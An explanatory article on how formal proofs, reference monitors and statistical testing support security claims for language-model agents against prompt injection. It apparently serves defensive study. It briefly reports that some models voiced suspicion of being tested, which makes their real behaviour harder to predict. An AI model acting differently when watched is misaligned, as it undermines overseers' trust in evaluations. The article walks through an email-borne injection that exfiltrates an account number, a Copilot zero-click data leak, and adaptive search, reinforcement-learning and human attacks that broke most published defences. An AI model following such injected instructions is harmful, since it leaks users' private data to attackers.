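# Formal proof and empirical testing as evidence for the security of language-model systems

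## Security claims, formal models and tests: the background

Language models are neural networks that produce text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now connect language models to inboxes, files, browsers and payment systems, so users have reason to care whether a stranger can turn these systems against them. The two main ways to gather evidence are to attack the system and count how often the attacks succeed, or to describe it mathematically and prove a theorem about the description. Computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about what testing and proof can each show. Language models make the argument harder to settle because they accept ordinary prose from anyone as input and nobody can reliably predict what they will do with it.

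### An assistant with an account number

An agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it call tools, for instance to read email, open files or make payments. The model itself only writes text. The program runs it in a loop, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes as a growing conversation. The program first sends the user's request to the model as a prompt. If the response encodes a request for a tool (a tool call), the program runs the tool and sends the result in the next prompt. The loop ends when the model writes a message for the user.

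*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses 25 small test cases for security proofs. One is an assistant that Alice asks to summarise an email. The assistant looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this task never requires it. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number written into the address. If the language model follows the instruction, the program makes the request and the attacker's web server logs the number, while Alice still sees a summary.

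The attack is a prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. It hides instructions in content the agent reads, so that the language model follows them. The injection is called indirect when, as here, the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to the way language models work. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent this by using queries with parameters, which make the database engine treat the visitor's text as data, whatever it contains. A language model doesn't separate commands from data in this way, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both Alice's request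 and the attacker's email. Filters for known phrases work poorly because an attacker can keep rephrasing, and David C advises designers to put deterministic safeguards outside the language model.

Attacks of this kind work on commercial products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three ways an email could make Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, send out its user's confidential data without the user opening the email or clicking on anything. In one, Copilot wrote the data into the address of an image, and the search engine Bing passed the data to the attacker's server by fetching that address. Microsoft has patched all three vulnerabilities, and the Cato AI Labs researchers who found them knew of no affected customers.

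A monitor is trusted code outside the language model that allows or denies each tool call. The idea comes from the reference monitor of 1970s computer security. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeat the classical requirements: a monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. Alice's monitor can be very small. It keeps a set of the tools that the assistant may use, at first Inbox and Fetch, and allows a call only if the tool is in the set. When the assistant reads an email, the monitor removes Fetch from the set. The language model may still follow the attacker's instruction and request the page, but the monitor denies the request, so no data leaves. Dongol calls this withdrawal of tools a fence. The fence applies after any email, malicious or honest, so the attacker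 can't get past it by rewording the email.

Whether the defence is enough depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker can control, see and do. Alice's attacker writes emails and sees the requests that reach the attacking server, but cannot alter the monitor or the steps that the assistant has planned. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the design, including the defence, and keeps adapting the attack to it. Dongol assumes a still stronger attacker, who also chooses which texts the language model treats as instructions and when it follows them, so the security argument does not depend on the model behaving sensibly. What the attacker can see matters just as much. If the monitor writes each denied request to a log that outsiders can read, the account number still leaks, because it was in the address of the denied request.

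### Claims about every email and claims about rates

"No email can make this assistant leak the account number" is an impossibility claim: no attacker within the threat model can bring about a stated bad event. Write $A$ for the set of emails the attacker could send, and $R$ for the possible outcomes of the random choices that a language model usually makes as it picks its words. The claim then has the form

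$$\text{for every } a \in A \text{ and every } r \in R:\ \text{not } \mathrm{Bad}(a, r),$$

where $\mathrm{Bad}(a, r)$ means that the account number reaches the attacker when the assistant processes email $a$ with random choices $r$. To refute it, an attacker needs one pair $(a, r)$ for which the bad event happens. A failed attack, on the other hand, strikes one pair off the list of those that might still succeed, and the list is long. Emails of exactly one hundred characters, in lower-case letters and spaces only, already number $27^{100}$, or about $10^{143}$. A million failures make no visible dent in that. Even sending the same email twice is a new test, since the random choices differ.

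*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes computer security as inherently asymmetric, in that an observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

The best-known statement of the point is older and concerns bugs. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in August 1969 that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" *Structured programming* gives the reason just before this remark, which is that a claim of correctness covers too many inputs for anyone to establish it by sampling. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), the second edition of a longer manuscript, presents the remark as the corollary to a worked example. A computer at Dijkstra's university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds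 each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be correct because they did not know in advance which ones they would ask for.

Alice is worse off than the users of the multiplier because her attacker can choose an email that makes the system fail, while nobody was looking for the pair of numbers that the circuit got wrong.

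The "never" in Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has only finitely many inputs, trying them all proves it correct. Dijkstra himself concluded only that testing is hopeless as long as one treats the mechanism as a black box, and he argued that the solution is to take its internal structure into account.

A rate claim is a different kind of statement. It might be that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time when someone draws them from a given distribution $D$:

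$$\Pr_{a \sim D,\; r}\,[\mathrm{Bad}(a, r)] < 0.01.$$

Sampling suits a claim like this. A tester draws attacks from $D$ and computes the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. The estimate improves with more attempts, and a single success no longer refutes the claim. Garby and colleagues ran their own agent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants attacks in the material an agent reads, and two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. That 0.15% is good evidence that the success rate on those attacks is below 1%, though the two successes rule out the claim that none of them works. Garby and colleagues also prove a security theorem about every program in the language they wrote the agent in. The two successes do not contradict it, because the theorem limits how secret or untrusted data can influence what an observer sees, while the benchmark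 scores whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

The weak spot of a rate claim is $D$. Narisetty and colleagues object that a fixed benchmark measures resistance to a known set of attacks, but readers treat the result as a measure of resistance to attackers. Attackers do not choose attacks at random or stop after one try. Narisetty and colleagues cite, among other figures, Anthropic's results for an older language model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. All three are valid rate claims about the same system, and which one is relevant to Alice depends on how many emails the attacker can send.

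### Soundness, and what it leaves out

A formal model is a mathematical description of a system, about which one can prove theorems. A soundness proof shows that whatever an enforcement or analysis method accepts has the stated property, in every case the formal model allows. For a monitor this means that no run it lets through contains the bad event. Completeness is the converse, that the method accepts everything which has the property:

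$$\text{sound: accepted} \Rightarrow \text{safe}, \qquad \text{complete: safe} \Rightarrow \text{accepted}.$$

Alice's fence is sound against leaks through Fetch, but it is not complete, because it also blocks some harmless calls. If she asks for a summary of an email and then for tomorrow's weather, the monitor blocks the call that would fetch the forecast. A fence can also make a whole task impossible. An assistant that answers emails has to send a message after reading one, and a fence around the sending tool prevents that. As Dongol notes, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, so somebody has to check separately whether the agent still gets its work done.

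Strict rules reduce the useful work a system can do, whether or not anyone has proved them sound. CaMeL, a well-known defence, tracks where data came from before it lets a tool use them. It has no soundness theorem of the kind Garby and colleagues prove for their own language, but they report that turning on its policy checks halves its usefulness on the banking tasks. A soundness proof gives no information about such losses, so ordinary tests have to measure them as a rate.

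### From the formal model to the running program

A soundness proof is about a formal model, and Alice runs a program. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, asked what such proofs deliver to the people who end up using the software. For a security property, the answer rests on an argument in three steps:

1. The formal model has the property.
2. The implementation conforms to the formal model.
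3. Therefore the implementation has the property.

Conformance is agreement between what an implementation does and what its formal model permits. In the simplest case, the implementation never does anything the formal model rules out.

The first step calls for proof because the formal model of Alice's assistant covers every possible email, and testing only a selection would run into the difficulty that Dijkstra described. A proof can cover all of them because it reasons from the monitor's rule and ignores the email's wording. Dongol has a theorem of this kind that applies to the fenced assistant, but the result holds only for what the formal model covers. *GIF* (2026), which develops a measure of information flow in language models, supports its mathematics with proofs verified by the proof-checking program Lean. It adds that such a certificate covers the mathematical claim under its stated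 hypotheses and "is not a verification of any deployed model".

Testing can help at the second step. Conformance is also a claim about everything the program might do, so Dijkstra's remark still applies. But the formal model already allows the language model to request any fetch, so a tester need not predict how it reads prose and mostly has to check the monitor and the code that connects it to the tools. Alice's monitor handles two tools, each either in the set or out of it, which makes four states. It responds to three kinds of event: a request to fetch, an attempt to read the inbox, and a reading from a trusted source such as her account record. A tester can try all twelve combinations in a morning. Twelve passes show that the monitor conforms only if its code depends on nothing else, such as the length of the web address, and somebody has to read the code to know that.

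*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) sets out formal conditions under which several agent defences in a chain remain secure together. Zheng and Yang tested a prototype with a trusted core of about 1,500 lines against 2,560 attacks, and none caused harm. The attacks cover 32 kinds of fault across four application domains. In one kind, for example, a component drops the label that records where a piece of data came from. When Zheng and Yang deliberately removed individual checks, between 4 and 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and domain got through, depending on the check. This shows that the tests can fail, which makes the full prototype's success meaningful. Zheng and Yang present their findings as conformance results under explicit assumptions, not as an estimate of how likely a real attack is to succeed.

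Another way is to shorten the second step. In the system of Garby and colleagues, the machine-checked theorems are about the interpreter itself, the code that calls the language model, which leaves less room for the code to differ from the mathematics.

The inference in the third step also has conditions. It is valid for a bad event that shows up in a single run, such as the account number appearing in the address of a fetched page, but properties that compare several runs can require a stricter kind of conformance. An example is noninterference, which means that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret inputs.

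Dijkstra wrote that if a proof assumes perfect arithmetic, nobody should be surprised when the program goes wrong on a computer whose arithmetic is imperfect. His remedy was to state from the start which properties of the machine the proof relies on. He described a well-intentioned mistake of his own. He and his colleagues had implemented the programming language ALGOL 60 so that "x = y" was true even when the two numbers differed in the last stored digit. As a result, a = b and b = c no longer guaranteed a = c, so a valid proof that used that step might not apply to their machine.

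A deployment assumption is a condition that a real agent system must meet before the theorem applies to it. Dongol lists seven. One is that the language model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor. Another is that the attacker cannot see what the agent does internally, so, for instance, showing Alice a reply must not load an image from an outside server. The image attack on Copilot that Infosecurity Magazine reported used this kind of opening. Bing made the request while fetching an image, so a fence that only withdrew the assistant's Fetch tool would not have stopped it.

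## What a run of passed tests can show statistically

Suppose a tester draws 300 attack emails independently from some distribution $D$ and sends them to Alice's assistant, which never reveals the account number. The 300 failed attacks support a claim about how often emails drawn from $D$ would succeed, and a short calculation gives the strongest such claim. They don't prove that a leak is impossible, since the 301st email could work.

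Let $p$ be the probability that an attack from $D$ succeeds. One attack fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent attacks all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a clean run would be a surprise. The tester can therefore rule out every $p$ that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The remaining values satisfy

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

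The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred attacks from $D$ succeed. The 95% describes the method, in that a run with no successful attacks has less than a 5% chance of occurring whenever the true success rate is above the bound.

A stronger claim needs proportionally more tests. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million attacks without a single success. At ten seconds per email, one after another, that takes most of a year. If one attack succeeds, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total.

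The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks such agents meet, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of scenarios, or about one in 44.

### Runs that are not independent

The formula assumes independent trials, and testers of agents often have fewer independent trials than runs. The banking test that Garby and colleagues used pairs 16 user tasks with 9 attacks, giving 144 pairs. They ran each pair three times with each of three language models. In 97 of the pairs, the attack is unlikely to succeed because it needs a tool call or file that the agent's plan for the task would never include. The other 47 pairs are more informative, and with each of two models, the agent resisted the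 attack in all 141 runs of them.

Garby and colleagues report a 95% interval of 92.4% to 100% for the resistance rate, based on 47 pairs. They use the Wilson score interval, a standard formula whose lower end is $n/(n+3.84)$ for $n$ trials without a failure. Treating the 141 runs as independent would have given 97.3% to 100%, but the three runs of each pair share the task, the injected text and the place where the agent finds it, and differ only in the language model's random choices. An injection that suits the task badly will probably fail all three times, so the second and third runs add little information.

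The two successes among the 1,296 runs fit this explanation. Both came from the same pair with the same language model, GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. If successes occurred at random, two would share the same pair and model about once in 650 times.

Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size. If there are $n$ runs in groups of $k$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same group, the effective number is

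$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With $n = 141$ and $k = 3$, this gives 141 when $\rho = 0$ and 47 when $\rho = 1$, so counting pairs is the cautious choice for repeated runs. That count may still be too high, because the pairs share tasks and attacks. For a claim about kinds of injection that nobody has written yet, the test provides at most nine observations, and nine trials with no successful injection only put an upper bound of 28% on the success rate.

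A browser test in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report released with the model) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and with the strongest safeguards on, all 1,100 failed. That bounds the success rate at 0.27% if one counts attempts and at 2.7% if one counts scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all within ten scenarios. If those successes had been scattered at random, they would have reached about 26 scenarios, and this clustering is a reason to distrust the smaller bound.

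### What repetition does for an attacker

An attacker who can send many emails needs only one of them to work. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If attempts succeed independently, the single-attempt attack success rate of $p = 4.7\%$ for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. Narisetty and colleagues place these figures in coding environments, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* traces them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, that benchmark covers tool use, and Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several language models. The coding test used a different attacker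 and gave much lower rates of 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200, with extended thinking on.

The likeliest reason for the gap between 99% and 63% is again clustering. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others hard, so the attempts do not all share one $p$. Write $p_i$ for the success rate in scenario $i$. Because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, averaging over scenarios always gives

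$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1 - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[p_i]\big)^k,$$

with equality (for $k > 1$) only if all scenarios are equally hard. A crude example comes close to the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the rest. The average for one attempt is then 4.7%, for ten attempts 34.1%, and for a hundred 63.0%. Other mixtures would fit too, and they differ in what happens after the hundredth attempt. In this one the attacker has already broken everything breakable, while in a mixture with many scenarios at, say, one in a thousand, the rate would keep climbing.

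The average can mislead Alice in either direction. If her assistant is like the 37%, an attacker gains nothing by trying repeatedly, but if it is like the rest, an attacker who sends a hundred emails will almost certainly succeed.

Language models of late 2026 resist single attempts much better. Anthropic's September card reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows these results with the older figures for Opus 4.5, and gives the values predicted by assuming independence in brackets. The two benchmarks differ, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others.

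| Language model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 33.6% (38.2%) | – | 63.0% (99.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% (5.8%) | 6.5% (8.6%) | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% (3.9%) | 4.8% (5.8%) | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.7% (0.7%) | 1.0% (1.0%) | – |

Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate, which Anthropic rounds to 0.1%, comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. At rates this low, an attacker is about fifteen times as likely to succeed with fifteen attempts as with one, and any clustering of successes is hard to see. Results for other developers' language models vary widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's results for attackers with 15 tries, which range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

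Successes cluster again when the attacks are longer. In the September coding test, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on, 0.3% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, those successes would be spread over about 18 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only seven.

### A bound for one source of attacks

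The bound on $p$ holds only for attacks from $D$, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution. Gray Swan also tried a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, in the same 40 scenarios. In 33 of them, the first version had failed in all 200 of its attempts against Sonnet 5. Assuming those attempts were independent, a tester could correctly have put the first version's success rate in any one of the 33 below 1.5%. The stronger version succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so it must have succeeded in at least 29 of the 33. Its success rate over all attempts was 19.5%.

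Changing the attack set can have a similar effect, even without a new attacker. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that in July 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%. The reported set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testers had started letting an older language model answer some of the requests that safety filters blocked. Anthropic found that this substitution did not make attacks more successful for the two Fable models. Anthropic also leaves out of the comparison any language model that took part in the competitions from which the attacks came, because people had tailored attacks to those models, which usually score worse.

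The test distribution can also be harsher than reality. Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used to score it and gave it 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each failed attempt risks detection. These differences are a fair reason to doubt that 19.5% of attacks on Sonnet 5 would succeed in practice, but nobody has a random sample of future attackers from which to estimate the real rate.

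A further assumption is that the language model behaves the same way in the test as in use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude. Anthropic said that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a language model is more careful when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate the failure rate even if the attacks come from exactly the right distribution.

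### Very small failure rates

Aircraft and reactor engineers faced the same statistical limit long before language models existed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without such an error, which is about 340,000 years on one test rig or 340 years on a thousand rigs running in parallel.

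In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that there is no statistical way around this problem. They considered extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers find and repair bugs, but this also takes far too much testing at such low rates. They also considered redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail in a given hour with probability 1 in 100,000, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability 1 in 10 billion. However, experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Establishing independence at the required rates would take as long as testing a single program against the same target failure rate.

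The same objection applies to layers of defence around an agent. In Anthropic's products, one layer checks incoming text for injected instructions and another checks outgoing tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If each layer missed one attack in a thousand, multiplying the rates would give one in a million, but only if attacks that get past the first layer are no more likely than others to get past the second. Confirming the combined rate directly would still take 3 million trials of the two layers together.

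Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a period without failures. Suppose that at the outset this person considers all values of the failure rate equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

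$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For $t = t_0$ this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of failing in the coming year. Similarly, for separate trials, after 300 failed attacks the chance that the next 300 from the same source all fail is $301/601$, again about one half. Anyone much more confident than that must have had other grounds for confidence before the tests, such as knowledge of how the system works. These results assume a flat starting belief, which is open to dispute. But a more favourable starting belief needs evidence of its own, and for a target of one failure in a billion hours, nearly all the confidence has to come from that belief rather than from the tests.

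Anthropic acknowledges in its September card that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test conversations to characterise. It regards this limit as inherent in behavioural testing.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

The zero-failure bound uses very little of what a tester could learn, because it records each attack only as a success or a failure. If an email fails to make the assistant leak, it counts the same whether its chance of success was 1% or one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of the lost information. They measure how close each query came to producing the bad output, then extrapolate from the closest ones to far more queries than were tested.

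Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability of a query, the probability that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One can estimate it by sampling many responses. For a specified output there is a cheaper way, since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the tester can compute the probability of the whole text from those. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each gets one response, the chance of at least one bad output is

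$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

This is the formula for repeated attempts with a separate rate for each query. Much of the risk often lies with the few largest $p_i$, and the largest in a million queries will usually exceed the largest in a thousand. The forecast therefore concerns the top end of the distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the small values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives fairly general conditions under which the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ eventually follows

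$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for some constants $a < 0$ and $b$. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they then read off the score at which $S(\psi) = 1/n$.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test set, and compared the forecast with the results from up to 90,000 others. The language models were Claude versions from 2024. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the researchers correctly forecast 75% of the time whether any query would produce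 the behaviour more than half the time.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they forecast how often highly dangerous queries would occur, from test sets of 1,000 that contained none, their own method was off by a factor of about 6 on average, while the bell curve was off by a factor of about 11,000. Both methods had the same data, and a test set cannot guarantee that the tail continues along the line through its ten highest points.

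For estimating rates, this improves on counting failures. A tester could measure how probable the leaking tool call was for each of a thousand attack emails, and get a usable warning about the next hundred thousand before any leak has occurred. The result is an estimate, without the guaranteed confidence level of the zero-failure bound. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while popular language models receive billions of queries a day. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that people trying to misuse the language model don't adapt to it, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may. An attacker who rewrites an email after seeing it fail is no longer drawing from the distribution that produced the ten highest scores.

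## Experiments in which attackers adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised with knowledge of the defence it faces. Since 2025 several research groups have tried such attacks on published defences for language models, and have broken most of those meant to recognise an injection or make the model ignore it. Monitors, which restrict what the agent can do, have held up better, though so far they have faced weaker attackers.

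### A benchmark with fixed attacks

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Garby and colleagues tested their banking agent. It simulates four settings, which *PI-Hunter* (2026) lists as banking, travel booking, the workplace chat service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Narisetty and colleagues count 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user task with a goal for the attacker. After each run, the benchmark checks the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

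AgentDojo also supplies the attack text. Its best-known template puts the attacker's instruction inside a message that says the instruction is important. Anyone designing a defence can read this template before building it.

### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences target prompt injection, but two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a language model.

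Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to set untrusted text apart, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds a prompt that its developers optimised against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the language model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker is unlikely to know. Data Sentinel prompts a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the user's request probably did not cause it.

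All four kinds of attack repeatedly generate candidate texts, score how close each one came to working, and revise the best ones.

- Gradient methods use the language model's parameters to work out which changes of token would make the desired output more probable. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text and used them only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a candidate, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per sample. Training then shifts its parameters towards whatever scored well. This attacker also received the part of each defence's paper that explains the method.
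- The search attack resembles breeding. One language model rewrites promising candidates from a pool and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the defended system.
- For the human attack, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission.

The budgets were generous on purpose, because the question was whether a defence could fail and not how cheaply.

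Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Attacks using search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. The table shows the results of search attacks on 80 AgentDojo cases for agents built on two language models from 2025.

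| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
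| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no defence (top row), search always succeeded against the Gemini agent, and most of the defences lowered that rate by ten percentage points or less. PIGuard lowered it the most, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some defences made a visible difference with GPT-5 Mini, but an attacker who succeeds in half of all cases is still a serious problem for Alice.

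People and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 20 (69%), people in all 29, and the fixed template in none. The gap between search and people overstates the difference in skill, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Often hundreds of people had tried a scenario, whereas the search had one run at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Most individual submissions also failed. In the MELON challenge, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded with any of the six language models.

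Earlier in the same year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50% against each one. They used 100 cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and two small language models with seven and eight billion parameters. Their attackers had full access to the models' parameters and to the defence, and optimised a string of text to place next to the injected instruction. With no defence, the agent built on Llama 3 had followed only 9% of the original injections, so the optimised text made the attacks stronger in general as well as cancelling the defences.

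### Why the original tests missed this

The original tests used attacks that were older than the defences, so developers could train on them or tune a filter to them. Zhan and colleagues tested one detector that flagged 61% of the original attacks. It flagged only 1% of the optimised attacks against one agent and 10% of those against the other.

In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed template never worked, even with no defence in place. A developer who tested any defence on this language model with the template alone would have measured 0% attack success and might have credited the defence. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspect that many newer language models were trained on such widely used templates.

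Some developers had also run optimisation attacks, but according to Nasr and colleagues, they usually ran a general-purpose algorithm on a small budget and did not tailor it to the defence. Thorough adaptive testing is still uncommon. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 defences meant to keep language models to their intended behaviour. Five had a full adaptive evaluation, seven had a partial one and eight had none.

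Alice's attacker may have neither the parameters of a commercial language model nor a research group's budget. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, who does not know which defence is present and sees only how often each candidate text succeeds. Over a small number of rounds, a language model uses the ranking of past candidates to guess the kind of defence and write a new candidate. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five of the ten defences tested had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent. Adapting the attacks raised the rate against all of these except Progent, a monitor.

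### Adaptive tests of monitors

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a system would certainly have failed, because the attacker's goal required a tool call outside the plan. They suggested testing these systems on tasks where the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

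Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. The check is deterministic, but in the configuration that Narisetty and colleagues tested in June 2026, a language model writes the rules and can widen them in response to tool outputs. Injected text can therefore reach the rule-writer. The researchers targeted the rule-writer with a template that presented the malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step. They used the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule-writer, took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and averaged the results over three runs.

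| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive result is harder to interpret, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one may be a bad attack. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise probably made the instruction less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. They did not test the disguised attack on the undefended agent, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the attack itself. The workspace row isn't evidence of Progent's effect, since the agent ignored those injections even without a defence.

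They acknowledge most of these limits. They tested one weak language model and one handwritten template, without optimisation, and they tried no attack that used only tools the rules already allowed. They say the result is consistent with monitors being harder to beat than detectors but does not establish it. They also have a commercial interest, because their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. Progent's developers had reported similar rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o.

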